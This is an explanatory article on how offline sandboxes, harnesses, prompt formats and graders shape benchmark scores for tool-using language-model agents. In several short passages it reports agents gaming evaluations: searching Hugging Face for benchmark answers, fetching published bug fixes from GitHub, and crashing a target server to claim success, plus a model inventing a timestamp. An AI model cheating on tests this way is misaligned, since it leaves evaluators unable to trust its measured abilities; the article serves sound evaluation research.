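# Offline sandboxes for measuring tool-using language-model agents

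## What an agent's score depends on

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop, where it can call tools and read what they return before it answers. The tools might search a database, edit a file, run code or send a message. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a rule for marking each attempt. They usually publish the result as one percentage beside the model's name, but that percentage depends on much besides the model. An offline sandbox is a local, resettable environment whose tools work without any live outside service. Evaluators can use one to keep the other conditions fixed and change them one at a time.

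### One episode, from prompt to grade

*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) describes a task in which a user wants to send a text message from a phone whose cellular service is off, but doesn't mention that it's off. The phone is simulated with a few small databases for contacts, messages and settings, and Python functions that read and change them.

The episode (one attempt at one task) opens with a prompt containing the user's request and a list of tools, with each tool's name, purpose and arguments. The model first asks the user, played by a second language model, for missing details. It then calls the tool `search_contacts` with the recipient's name. Software outside the model picks the call out of the generated text, runs the function and adds the result, a phone number, to the conversation. The model runs again on the longer text and calls `send_message`, which fails with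 a connection error because cellular service is off. The model turns the service on with another call, repeats the call to `send_message`, which now succeeds, and replies to the user.

Lu and colleagues grade the agent against "milestones" they wrote for the task, rather than one exact sequence of calls. The cellular setting must change to on and the agent must search correctly for the contact, in either order. A correct `send_message` call must follow both, and the message database must end up holding the right number and roughly the right text. A program scores how well the agent's run matches these milestones, from 0 to 1. Other tasks have "minefields", events that set the score to zero if they happen. In one of these tasks, the agent has no way to learn the current time, and GPT-4 scored zero because it made up a timestamp and passed it to a tool.

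Five parts produced that result. The *model* turns text into more text. The *harness*, also called a scaffold, is the software around the model that writes the prompt, parses and runs the calls, manages the history and stops the episode. The *environment* is what the tools act on, here the databases. The *task* sets the request, the starting state and what counts as success, and the *grader* applies that standard. The grader needs its own access to the environment because an agent's final message can be false. In an example from Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent says it has booked a flight, but success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

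The loop also has a compact mathematical form. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, write the action at step *t* as a draw from the model's output distribution:

aₜ ~ π( · | c(sₜ))

Here sₜ is the full state of the episode, and c is the harness's rule for turning that state into text. The model receives only that text, c(sₜ). The tool's result then goes into the next state, and the loop repeats. If the harness drops the connection error from the history, the model's next input won't include it.

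This loop took its familiar form in October 2022, when *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues) prompted a model to alternate written "thoughts", which change nothing outside the text, with actions and observations. Benchmarks of tool calling followed in 2023. *API-Bank* (Li, Zhao and colleagues) built a runnable system of 73 tools with 314 annotated dialogues. It reset its databases before each evaluation and wrote recorded search results into the tools to keep replies constant. ToolBench, also from 2023, covered over 16,000 real interfaces but relied on live services. *StableToolBench* (2024) put a store of saved responses and a simulator in front of them. The environments of 2024, including ToolSandbox, gave more weight to how calls change state, so a call could fail because of what an earlier one had or hadn't done.

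### Five conditions and one number

With the parts named, the score can be written as a function:

S = f(M, Q, A, F, B)

M is the model, and Q is the task set, including its environment and grader. A is tool access, which covers the tools the agent can call and the information they can reach. F is the prompt format, or how the task, tool definitions, calls and results appear in the text the model receives. B is the interaction budget, which limits steps, calls, tokens, time or submissions. S is the average grade the agent would get over many repeats. Because the model's output varies between runs, a single evaluation only estimates S.

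Zhang and colleagues use a coarser version with two arguments, model and harness. Splitting the harness into access, format and budget is useful because an evaluator can vary each of them, though they overlap somewhat. Taking away a tool also shortens the prompt, and a rule for retrying malformed calls affects both format and budget. A model's name doesn't always identify M exactly, either. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that some providers swap the weights behind an unchanged address without notice, and that some resellers serve copies at different numerical precision under the same name.

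Now suppose that one company reports 62% for model 1 on some benchmark and a university group reports 54% for model 2. The gap of eight points is

f(M₁, Q, A₁, F₁, B₁) − f(M₂, Q, A₂, F₂, B₂)

and even with identical tasks, four arguments have moved. Model 1 may be better. It may also have had a search tool that model 2 lacked, or a hundred steps where model 2 had twenty. It could even be the worse model, with a harness that more than made up for it. All of these stories predict the same eight points, so the two published numbers cannot decide between them. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, call this an identification problem, in the statistician's sense: the data do not single out a cause.

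Published scores for different models often come from different scaffolds. Kapoor and colleagues looked at earlier results for nine agent benchmarks and found only two on which anyone had run the same scaffold with four or more of the models in their study. Conditions other than the model can also change the ranking, because they don't shift every model's score by the same amount. Zhang and colleagues point out that a harness that makes the model check its own work should help an overconfident model more than a cautious one. Averaging over more benchmarks doesn't obviously help, because each benchmark has its own harness and there is no reason to expect the harness effects to cancel.

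Zhang and colleagues also make the stronger claim that on long tasks, among leading models of similar ability, the choice of harness often changes scores at least as much as the choice of model. The identification problem would remain even if harness effects were modest, provided they were about as large as the gaps people want to explain.

### Changing one thing

The remedy is to move one argument and leave the others alone. An *ablation* removes or changes one component of a configuration (a model in a particular harness with particular settings) and keeps the rest. A *matched comparison* runs two alternatives on the same tasks under the same remaining conditions. In the notation above:

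- Ablation of a search tool: f(M₁, Q, *with search*, F, B) − f(M₁, Q, *without search*, F, B)
- Matched comparison of two models: f(*M₁*, Q, A, F, B) − f(*M₂*, Q, A, F, B)

If two attempts at a task differ in only one component, any difference in their results comes from that component or from chance. *When Agents Fail* (2026) makes this kind of comparison on a large scale. It runs every combination of four models and four harnesses four times on the same tasks from four benchmarks. It then compares attempts that share a task and a repetition number but differ in only the model or only the harness.

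Changing one component can change several things at once. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of harnesses on medical tasks, keeps the tasks, model weights, serving software, context window, time limit and random seeds the same when it swaps harnesses. Each harness still runs as its makers released it, with its own prompts, tool formats, retry rules and stopping rules. The comparison is a fair test of which harness does better, but it cannot show whether the retry rule or the prompt wording caused the difference, because those changed together.

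An ablation can also show that a part matters without showing why. Yao and colleagues deleted the written thoughts from their example prompts and kept the actions. The same model's accuracy fell from 27.4% to 25.7% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from several Wikipedia passages, and from 60.9% to 58.9% on FEVER, a set of claims to verify. They took the drop as evidence that reasoning guides action. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later reported further ablations, which varied the example prompts in other ways on tasks such as the household text game ALFWorld. It found that performance there depended mainly on how closely the worked examples resembled the problem at hand, and that the interleaved reasoning played little role. These tests covered different tasks, so they don't refute the two-point drops, but they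 do weaken Yao and colleagues' explanation.

### What going offline removes

When tools reach live services, the score also depends on the state of the outside world on the day of the run, which nobody chose. *ParaTool* (2026) lists the usual problems with live interfaces: endpoints go offline, quotas run out, and response formats change. As a result, two evaluators can run the same configuration a month apart and get different scores.

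Zhu, Sun and colleagues took three web-search tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard and ran the same agent on each task twice, once on the live web and once on saved pages, with identical prompts, tools and step limits. The agent answered all three tasks correctly using the saved pages and none correctly using the live web. In the first task, which asked for China's richest person in April 2025, the live search returned an outdated snippet and the agent repeated the name in it. In the second, a school's live website returned an "access forbidden" error for every request, and the agent used up its twenty steps without finding a page that could confirm the headmaster's name.

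In the third failure, the task depended on the hometown of the fighter Jon Jones. The live search engine ranked Endicott, New York, first, while the saved pages favoured Rochester, and the agent went on to research the wrong mayor. Nothing in the record of that run looks like an outage, so a changed page can be mistaken for a reasoning error, though three chosen cases can't show how often this happens. The Jones case also shows that a frozen environment, though stable, can favour the expected answer more than the live web does. Both towns have a claim to him, and the saved pages favour the one in the answer key because the curators collected them to match the task as its writers understood it.

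Running agents offline also prevents one way of cheating. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that searched for the benchmark itself on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, instead of solving the task. Hamin and Edelman, writing in 2025 for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), call this "solution contamination". In CAISI's logs, successes that depended on it made up at least 0.3% of attempts on Cybench, a set of security challenges, and at least 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, advises evaluators to disable internet access wherever a task doesn't need it.

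Taking a sandbox offline doesn't remove answers that the model absorbed in training or stop an agent from exploiting the grader. In at least 4.8% of logs from one of CAISI's internal benchmarks, the agent succeeded by crashing the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. Some randomness also remains. According to the guidance, results can vary with how the provider batches requests, even at the sampling setting meant to make a model's output repeatable.

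Results obtained under fixed conditions may not hold under others. For example, if every model is tested in the same harness, the models' ranking may change in a different one. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore describe the shared harness in *UniACE*, a framework for running several benchmarks, as an explicit condition of the test, and do not claim that it removes harness effects.

Sandbox tests also lose some realism. Zhu, Sun and colleagues accept this and compare a sandbox to a written examination, which cannot cover everything a job involves but gives comparable marks. They add that a candidate who fails the examination is unlikely to succeed in practice. This part of the analogy is weaker, because a model can fail in a shared harness whose call format doesn't suit it and still do well in a product designed around it.

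### Comparing models and comparing products

Whether that failure should count against the model depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Someone choosing or studying a model wants to know how much it contributes when the rest of the system is held constant, while someone buying a finished agent wants to know how well the whole system works, including its prompts, tools and memory.

SWE-bench, the software benchmark from which the 500 bugs come, serves both purposes. Its full leaderboard accepts any system, from a simple loop to a setup that runs many attempts and reviews them. Its "bash only" view puts every model in the same minimal harness, mini-SWE-agent, which provides only a command line. Even in this view, the maintainers warn that results from releases 1.x and 2.x of the harness aren't necessarily comparable. Release 1.x reads actions from the model's plain text, while 2.x uses the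 structured tool calls that model providers support. The maintainers also set the sampling temperature to zero for 1.x where possible and leave it unset for 2.x.

To compare models, the evaluator fixes A, F, B and the tasks, and changes only M. To compare products, the evaluator fixes the tasks, the starting states and the grader, lets each maker choose the rest, and records the resources each system used. The resulting score measures the model and harness together. Mixing the two designs produces scores that are hard to use. Zhu, Sun and colleagues say that if a rival's model runs inside a product that a company tuned for its own model, the score measures how well the rival's model works in a product designed for another model.

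Identical settings aren't always the right control, even for comparing models. Under the International Network's guidance, scoring should always be comparable, but how strictly prompts and settings must match depends on the goal. A prompt that works badly with one model gives little information about what that model could do. Evaluators who want to measure the most each model can achieve may therefore tune the prompt for each, using tasks that don't count toward the reported score. Whether "the same conditions" should mean the same prompt or an equally suitable one is still disputed.

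In January 2026, CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent methods as "only beginning to emerge". Until they are established, readers at least need to know how each score was produced. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) recommends that reports give at least the model version, the harness, the tool privileges, the retry and timeout rules, the execution environment and, where available, token use and records of the runs. These details don't make scores from different setups comparable, but they let a reader see how many of the five conditions changed.

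## How an offline sandbox is built and graded

### Building the environment

To change one condition at a time, an evaluator needs an environment that starts in the same state and responds the same way in every run. The builder first specifies that starting state, such as database rows, a folder of files or saved web pages. UniACE, by Zhu, Li and colleagues, stores each task as an instruction, a set of tools, a starting environment and an answer key that the agent never sees.

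The tools come next. Each is a function that takes the current state and the arguments of a call, and returns a new state and a reply. For the state, Zhu, Li and colleagues write

Eₜ₊₁ = δ(Eₜ, aₜ)

Here Eₜ is the environment's state at step *t*, aₜ is the agent's action, and the transition function δ represents the combined code of all the tools. In the text-message task from ToolSandbox, E holds the cellular setting, the contacts and the sent messages. Calling `search_contacts` doesn't change E, and neither does calling `send_message` while cellular service is off. In harder tasks, Lu and colleagues nest such conditions, so the agent must turn off low-battery mode before it can turn on cellular service.

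If δ contains no randomness, the starting state and the sequence of calls determine every later state and every reply. Two runs from the same starting state can then differ only if the model makes different calls. Builders who want a little randomness, such as an occasional timeout, can make it repeatable with a seed, the number that starts a random-number generator. The sandbox also needs a fixed date, because otherwise a request to book a table for "this Friday" would refer to a different day each week.

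Each attempt also needs its own copy of the environment, because otherwise a message that one agent sent would still be there when the next agent starts. Zhu, Li and colleagues copy files and databases for every task. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026), a benchmark that uses copies of office software such as Slack and Google Calendar, gives every run a separate area of one database, so many runs can happen at once. A builder can check that an environment resets properly by comparing its state after a reset with its original state. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) included this test in an audit of simulated tools from four benchmarks and reported no leaks between attempts.

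The builder then must cut the agent off from the network. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, compared coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, whose bugs were fixed long ago in public repositories. In early runs with web access, agents fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked all traffic except the connection to the model. They enforced the block at the network layer, which also stops an agent without a search tool from downloading files through the command line.

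CAISI's much lower figure for the same benchmark, at least 0.1%, counts only successes that depended on a published solution. The 71% counts every trial that fetched the fix, whether or not the fix changed the outcome. The models and settings also differed. Still, fetching the fix this often would make it very hard to tell what a score from those runs measured.

The last part is the log. A useful log includes each prompt, call, reply and error, along with the sandbox's state at the start and end. Zhu, Li and colleagues keep these records so they can later measure other qualities, such as safety, without rerunning the agents.

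### Five designs and where they break

Sandboxes differ mainly in where the tools' replies come from. In the simplest, a program generates the tasks and computes every reply. *ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) has 6,800 tasks of this kind in four small simulated worlds, covering database records, search, files and scheduling. Each task has a fault plan, which might make the second call to a particular tool time out. Other faults include rate limits, refused permissions, changes to a tool's interface and misleading error messages. Repeating the same calls triggers the same faults, so a developer can test a new retry rule on the failures that the old one could not handle, although an agent that makes different calls may never trigger them.

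However, only 56% of the instructions in the training portion are unique. Sigdel and Baral also tested three scripted programs but no language model. Each program solved 25% of the 1,000 test tasks. They solved about half of the tasks with timeouts or changed interfaces, but none of the tasks with rate limits or refused permissions. Until an agent solves one of the tasks in that second group, it is unclear whether they are hard or impossible.

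Simulated applications hold richer state. ToolSandbox has 34 tools and 1,032 test scenarios. In τ-bench, a benchmark from 2024, the agent plays a customer-service assistant, and the airline version keeps its flights, reservations and users in local files. AppWorld imitates a collection of everyday apps. The question for all of them is how closely the imitation has to match a real service. Pysklo and colleagues give a precise condition. If *f* is the real service and *f̂* the copy, they require

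f(r, S) = f̂(r, S) for every state S and every request r in R*

where R* is the set of requests that the benchmark's tasks use. The copy must return the same reply and reach the same new state, but only for those requests. Pysklo and colleagues built their copies from public specifications and tested them against the real services. An agent that tries an unusual request outside R* gets a reply that nobody has checked.

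The simulated user can also be a source of error. In ToolSandbox, it invented facts or ignored its instructions in about 8% of conversations. The rate was similar for three agents, so these errors probably add more noise than bias to a comparison. ToolSandbox also isn't fully offline, because although Lu and colleagues wrote most tools in Python where they could, some, such as the stock search, call live services.

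A more serious problem is a tool that doesn't match its description. Bellibatlu and colleagues checked 34 state-changing tools and confirmed seven defects. In τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, the description of a tool that adds mobile data requires the phone line to be active. The code that should enforce this is commented out, so an agent can add data to a suspended line and bill the customer for it.

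MedAgentBench, where agents work on simulated patient records, is the clearest example of a sandbox that reports changes without making them. When an agent tries to change a record, the tool replies that the request "executed successfully", but no code makes the change. The benchmark's paper describes this deliberate simplification, but the agent isn't told about it, and the grader accepts the success message as evidence. Across twelve models, scores on tasks that require changing a record range from 0% to 71.33%. These scores measure whether the agent sent the right content.

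Bellibatlu and colleagues chose some of the 34 tools for their known defects, so seven in 34 is not an error rate. They did check all 25 state-changing tools in AgentDojo, a security benchmark, and at least five did not match their descriptions. How much such defects distort scores is less clear. When Bellibatlu's team replayed ten of τ²-bench's reference solutions, none triggered a defect and no verdict changed. They then built 1,120 sequences that suspend a phone line, add data to it and resume it. The grader gave every sequence full marks with the defective tool and failed every one with the repaired tool. It is unknown how often real agents take such a path.

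For web search, a builder can save pages and run a local search engine over them, as BrowseComp-Plus does for a set of hard search questions. For the web tasks of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), Zhu, Li and colleagues saved the pages that the benchmark lists as its sources, added pages from a second search with each task's query, and mixed in irrelevant text. A language model then summarized the pages. An agent that follows a good lead to a page nobody saved will reach a dead end that it would not have reached on the live web. This probably affects agents with unusual but sound search strategies the most.

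A container is an isolated file system and set of processes, so it can hold the actual code, command line and tests that a programmer would use instead of imitations. But real software often needs a network connection. Liu and Han dropped eight of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because checking the answers requires a public web service. One of their harnesses, OpenCode, downloads a search program the first time it needs one, which fails offline, so they installed the program in advance. Otherwise, OpenCode would have lacked a search tool, and they would have measured the effect as a weakness of the harness itself.

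The fifth design uses a language model to imitate the tools. StableToolBench does this when it has no saved response to return. *C-World* (Xi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) can also imitate tools that don't exist yet. Its simulator reads the tool's definition, a hand-written card on how tools of that kind usually respond, and a log of the session so far, then writes a plausible reply. This makes it easy to cover thousands of tools. But the simulator relies on its log to keep its replies consistent, and it can still contradict an earlier one. The simulator is also a second model whose version affects the score.

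*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites a false-positive rate of 31.2% for safety tests that rely on imitated tools. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a review of research on tool use, notes that StableToolBench changed both the tools and the grading procedure. StableToolBench scores therefore need separate validation before they can be used as a measure of success with live services.

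### How graders decide

The simplest grader compares the agent's answer with a stored one. This works for a question with one short answer. For tasks that change something, where the agent's message can be false, the grader can compare the final state with the correct one. Zhu, Li and colleagues create the correct state by replaying a reference sequence of calls from the same start. They then compare hashes, which are short fingerprints of the whole state:

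S_env = 1 if H(E_agent) = H(E_reference), and 0 otherwise

If the task also requires a correct reply, they multiply S_env by the score for the reply, so the agent needs both. They took this method from τ-bench. On this account, τ-bench uses a fixed sequence of actions only to produce the target state, and an agent may reach that state through any actions. Lu and colleagues instead describe τ-bench as requiring the agent to follow one fixed sequence.

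With a hash, a difference in any field fails the task, even if that field is irrelevant. Pysklo and colleagues instead list the rows that the agent added, deleted or changed, and test conditions on that list, such as whether it contains exactly one new event with the right title. The list also shows side effects, such as an unrelated deletion.

Milestones also check events during a run. Two experts wrote and tested ToolSandbox's milestones by hand, whereas *DynSTEER* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generates them. A language model drafts several plans for a task, a program keeps the steps that appear in most of the valid plans, and rules or model judges score the part of the run leading to each step. On ToolSandbox, this method spread the scores of four models over 8.4 points, compared with 5.2 points when a judge scored each run as a whole. A wider spread makes models easier to tell apart,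 but it doesn't show that the scores are more accurate.

A model judge can also grade the whole task from the record of the run. It can accept answers that no rule covers, and it can agree closely with people. On 300 runs, the judge that Zhu, Li and colleagues chose reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.95 with human labels. Two human annotators reached 0.97 with each other. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1.

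The text-message task shows how graders can disagree. Suppose that the reference solution searches for the contact, turns cellular service on and sends the message. Four agents all deliver the right text to the right number:

| Calls, in order | Fixed sequence | Final state | Milestones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, turn on service, send | Pass | Pass | Full score |
| Turn on service, search, send | Fail | Pass | Full score |
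| Search, send (error), turn on service, send | Fail | Pass | Full score |
| Turn on service, send to a number the user supplied | Fail | Pass | Partial score |

The second agent did nothing wrong. If *a* is turning on the service and *b* is the search, then

δ(δ(E, a), b) = δ(δ(E, b), a)

because the search doesn't change the state. A final-state grader accepts any order of calls that leads to the same state. Sending the message and turning on the service can't trade places in this way, because a message sent first never arrives.

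The fourth agent loses credit under milestones for a sensible shortcut because whoever wrote them assumed the agent would need to search. Final-state grading can instead give credit to an agent that skips a required step. If a shop requires an identity check before any refund, an agent that skips the check can still leave the database in the correct state. The grader needs to check the order of calls in that case because the order is part of the task.

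### What audits of graders found

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts review 496 attempts from four tool-calling benchmarks. The experts could see the calls, replies and changes of state, and they disagreed with 92 of the official verdicts (18.5%). Two of the benchmarks, MCP-Atlas and LiveMCPBench, use tools that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools.

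| Benchmark | Grader | Attempts | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench Retail | Database hash and checks on the reply | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
| BFCL v4 | Form of the call and simulator state | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| MCP-Atlas | Model judge, claim by claim | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| LiveMCPBench | Model judge | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |

Both kinds of grader made many mistakes. In one τ²-bench task, a user cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent made all five expected calls, left the database in the right state and answered $708, the sum of the two remaining bookings. The grader failed it because the reply didn't contain "1628", a total that includes the cancelled flights. In another task, a user wanted to return two orders. The agent transferred the user to a human without making the return, and the grader passed the attempt because the expected database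 was also unchanged.

LiveMCPBench scores were also unstable. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same configuration on its 95 tasks 23 times, and the scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. The judge writes new criteria for every task on each run, but the agent's behaviour also varied, so the spread doesn't show how much of the instability comes from the judge.

The audit warrants some caution. Vaghasiya and colleagues offer their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, and report that its verdicts match expert opinion 95.5% of the time. They acknowledge that Tool-Veritas used different tasks and models, so the comparison isn't controlled. They also list the flight example under the retail tasks, which suggests that their own records contain errors.

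Whether grading errors spoil a comparison depends on whether they affect all models equally. Let *p* be a model's true success rate, α the share of its successes that the grader fails, and β the share of its failures that the grader passes. The observed score is then

(1 − α)p + β(1 − p) = β + (1 − α − β)p

If α and β are the same for two models and sum to less than 1, the better model still scores higher, but the gap is multiplied by 1 − α − β. But suppose two models both succeed 70% of the time, β is zero, and the grader fails 5% of one model's successes and 15% of the other's, perhaps because the second model words its replies differently. The observed scores are then 66.5% and 59.5%, a seven-point gap between equally good models. The audit covered only one model per benchmark, so it can't show which case is more common.

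### Live and recorded runs compared

Zhu, Li and colleagues measured how much scores can change when agents use saved pages instead of live web access. They used the web-search tasks from BFCL and the research tasks from MultiAgentBench, and ran two models on each in both settings with the same harness.

| Tasks | Model | Live score | Recorded score | Input tokens per task, live | Input tokens per task, recorded |
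|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL web search | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 24.5% | 59.0% | 126,900 | 16,900 |
| BFCL web search | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 71.0% | 78.5% | 66,200 | 36,800 |
| MultiAgentBench research | Llama-3.1-70B | 26.3% | 33.3% | 141,500 | 51,700 |
| MultiAgentBench research | GPT-4o-mini | 30.6% | 68.3% | 181,300 | 184,400 |

All four scores rose with the recording, two of them by more than 34 points. Zhu, Li and colleagues reject the conclusion that the live web's instability accounts for the full difference, because the recording changed more than stability.

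The saved collection includes the reference pages behind the official answers, while the live agents had to find those pages and get past sites that block automated visitors. The saved evidence was also cleaner. In one live run, a Wikipedia page came back as about 13,000 characters that began with menus and links. The saved extract that an agent used on the same task had 176 characters and named one person, who was the expected answer. That extract ranks the person second by wealth, but the question asks for the richest, so a short record can point to the answer without fully supporting it.

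In terms of the score f(M, Q, A, F, B), the recording changed both tool access, A, and format, F, and also removed the drift of the live web. Judging by the token counts, the relative importance of these changes seems to have differed between models. Qwen3-30B-A3B took the same average number of steps in both settings but read about an eighth as much text with the recording, so cleaner pages may explain much of its gain. GPT-4o-mini read slightly more text with the recording and still more than doubled its score, which suggests that its gain came from better evidence. To isolate the effect of drift, an evaluator could save the live replies exactly as they arrived, including menus and errors, and compare replays of them with fresh live runs.

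### Do offline results carry over to live tools?

These results give some support to an old objection that recorded tools misrepresent live ones. A sandbox that raises a score from 30.6% to 68.3% clearly doesn't predict live performance. It could still rank models correctly, and in the UniACE comparison the same model of each pair led in both settings. But Gemini-2.5-Flash's lead over Qwen3-30B-A3B shrank from 46.5 points live to 19.5 with the recording, while GPT-4o-mini's lead over Llama-3.1-70B grew from 4.3 points to 35.0. Two pairs are too few to establish that a sandbox usually preserves the ranking.

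Other comparisons found closer agreement. *MapSatisfyBench* (2026), a benchmark for map assistants, ran two model settings on 100 tasks with live tools and again with saved or simulated replies. Results were close, with a small advantage offline, which the paper attributes to cleaner replies, since real services sometimes return empty or incomplete results. *DR³-Eval* (2026), which tests agents that write research reports, compared its fixed document collection with live search and found no obvious systematic bias. The evidence that models relied on in live runs overlapped heavily with the documents in the collection. Each benchmark's makers ran the check themselves and had an interest in the result, but the findings make sense, because using a recording should affect results less when the saved material resembles what agents would have found anyway.

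The evidence for imitated tools is weaker than it first appears. Xi and colleagues ran nine models on 50 tasks with live tools and with their simulator, and report a rank correlation of 0.883. Spearman's formula for this correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models. The published tables give 0.883 if the live ranking is the one after the first turn, when Σd² is 14. With the overall live scores, Σd² is 48 and the correlation falls to 0.60. GPT-5.2, for instance, ranks third with the simulator and seventh in the full live results. So the simulator matched the opening of the live runs well and the complete runs much less well.

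Safety tests suggest that sandboxes may also err in the opposite direction, making agents look better behaved than they are. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* found that benchmarks with more realistic environments consistently report more unsafe behaviour than less realistic ones that test similar risks. The benchmarks also differ in their tasks and graders, so realism may not fully explain the difference.

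*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) responds that comparing models requires matched conditions, not a full copy of deployment. An evaluator can even keep the live tools and run the models in pairs several times, so that both face similar conditions. Controlled and live tests provide different evidence, and neither replaces the other. This is a good defence of using sandboxes to compare models, as long as nobody presents the scores as forecasts of performance in deployment.

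All of these comparisons concern the scores or rankings of whole configurations. None checks whether an ablation, such as removing a tool or adding a retry rule, has the same effect offline as it does live. The effect of a retry rule may differ because saved replies rarely fail. The rule is therefore rarely triggered in a recorded sandbox and may look worthless there, even if it would help with live services that often time out. Planted faults like those in ToolMisuseBench bring the failures back, but the builder decides how often they occur. Unless those rates come from the logs of real services, the measured benefit of the retry rule depends partly on the builder's choice.

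## Fixing the prompt format and the tool interface

### What the format includes

Even when a sandbox's tools reply the same way every time, the harness still decides how the model sees the task and which of its outputs count as tool calls. These decisions make up the prompt format, F in the score function. It has six main parts, and harnesses differ on all of them:

| Part | One choice | Another choice |
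|---|---|---|
| System prompt | About 200 words that fix only the output format | About 2,000 words with worked examples and a planning procedure |
| Tool descriptions | Prose | A JSON Schema, which lists each field, its type and its allowed values |
| Call syntax | A line of text or a structured call | Python code that calls the tools as functions |
| Error messages | "Invalid tool call" | The field that failed and the value it needed |
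| Results | Text added to one running chat | Separate fields for actions, results and errors |
| Retained history | Drop the oldest messages | Summarize them |

Both system prompts in the first row are real examples from Zhu, Sun and colleagues. The short one belongs to BFCL and the long one to smolagents, an open-source library for building agents. Other differences come from the model providers. For example, OpenAI's interface rejects a loosely typed dictionary as a tool argument, while Google's Gemini software accepts one. A harness that supports both therefore needs either a narrower tool or two versions of it.

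The effect of one part of the harness can depend on other conditions, such as the size of the context window, which is the amount of text a model can take in at once. *Harness or Model?* (2026) describes an experiment by Lewis in which the harness shortened older tool results as the window filled up. This roughly doubled the share of target tests that the agent's code fixed when the window was small, but made almost no difference when it was large.

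Call syntax can cause more abrupt failures. In the text-message task, suppose the model wants to look up Anna's number. In a text format like ReAct's, it writes:

```
Action: search_contacts
Action Input: {"name": "Anna"}
```

As a structured call, the same request is:

```
{"name": "search_contacts", "arguments": {"name": "Anna"}}
```

A parser written for one of these formats won't find a call in the other. Even an extra comma after `"Anna"` makes the JSON invalid. A strict parser then records a failed call, while a tolerant one ignores the comma and runs the search.

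Many models must also put special markers around a structured call so that the parser can tell it from ordinary text. If the markers are missing or wrong, the harness may receive a normal reply with an empty list of calls, just as it does when a model does not attempt a call.

### Calls lost between the model and the tool

Wang and Sang (2026), in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, measured how much this kind of mismatch can distort a score. Let Y be the text that the model generates, let C(Y) be 1 if that text contains an intended call, and let P(Y) be whatever the parser extracts. The interface hides a call when

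C(Y) = 1 but P(Y) = ∅

A benchmark normally computes its score from P(Y), so a hidden call looks like inaction.

Wang and Sang tested the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open family of coding models, on vLLM, a program for running models. The vLLM documentation recommends a parser called Hermes for Qwen2.5 models in general. With Hermes, the model scored 0% on BFCL's simple Python tasks. When they switched to an adapter made for the Coder models and kept the weights, tasks and scorer the same, the score rose to 96%. On BFCL's basic multi-turn tasks, it rose from 0% to 19%.

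The adapter consists of a template, which writes the tool definitions into the prompt, and a parser, which looks for calls in the model's output. Wang and Sang tried all four combinations of standard and replacement parts on 200 opening requests. Replacing both parts yielded 196 calls, and the other three combinations yielded none. The template influences how the model marks its calls, so the template and parser have to match. An evaluator who changed one part at a time, as ablations usually do, would have concluded that neither part mattered.

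Most of the lost calls were correct. Wang and Sang ran a separate program over the model's 100 saved replies to the simple Python tasks and recovered 97 well-formed calls. Of these, 92 passed BFCL's official check, although the model's official score on those tasks was zero.

A mismatch can also hide differences between models. In another test, which gave five sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder a single tool for running code, Hermes parsed no calls from any of them. Yet the share of replies containing something shaped like a call rose from 0% for the smallest model to 80% for the largest. These figures are approximate because they come from a pattern-matching program. A benchmark that counted only parsed calls would have shown no difference in how often the five models tried to use the tool.

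Restoring the calls doesn't guarantee better results. On 115 retail tasks from τ-bench, the new adapter raised executed calls from 0 to 636, but solved tasks rose only from 7 to 10, which could be due to chance. The seven earlier successes involved no tool calls, presumably because the right outcome for those tasks was an unchanged database.

Lost calls can also distort a comparison of formats. On 100 coding problems, the 7-billion-parameter model passed 53 with structured calls and the Hermes parser, and 74 with ReAct-style text. With the matching adapter, the model passed 62 with structured calls, which reduced the gap from 21 points to 12, although a nine-point improvement on 100 problems may be chance.

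### Original code against a shared harness

Differences in format are much harder to trace when the whole harness changes. Zhu, Li and colleagues compared models' scores in UniACE, the framework that runs several benchmarks in one harness, with the same models' scores from the benchmarks' original code. AgentBench, in the first rows below, is an early collection of agent tasks.

| Tasks | Model | Original code | Shared harness |
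|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBench Database | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| AgentBench Database | Llama-2-70B | 13.0% | 55.5% |
| τ-bench Retail | GPT-4o | 61.2% | 28.7% |
| τ-bench Retail | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.0% | 55.7% |
| τ²-bench Retail | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.1% | 45.6% |
| τ²-bench Retail | GPT-4.1-mini | 61.4% | 40.4% |
| τ²-bench Telecom | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.2% | 85.1% |
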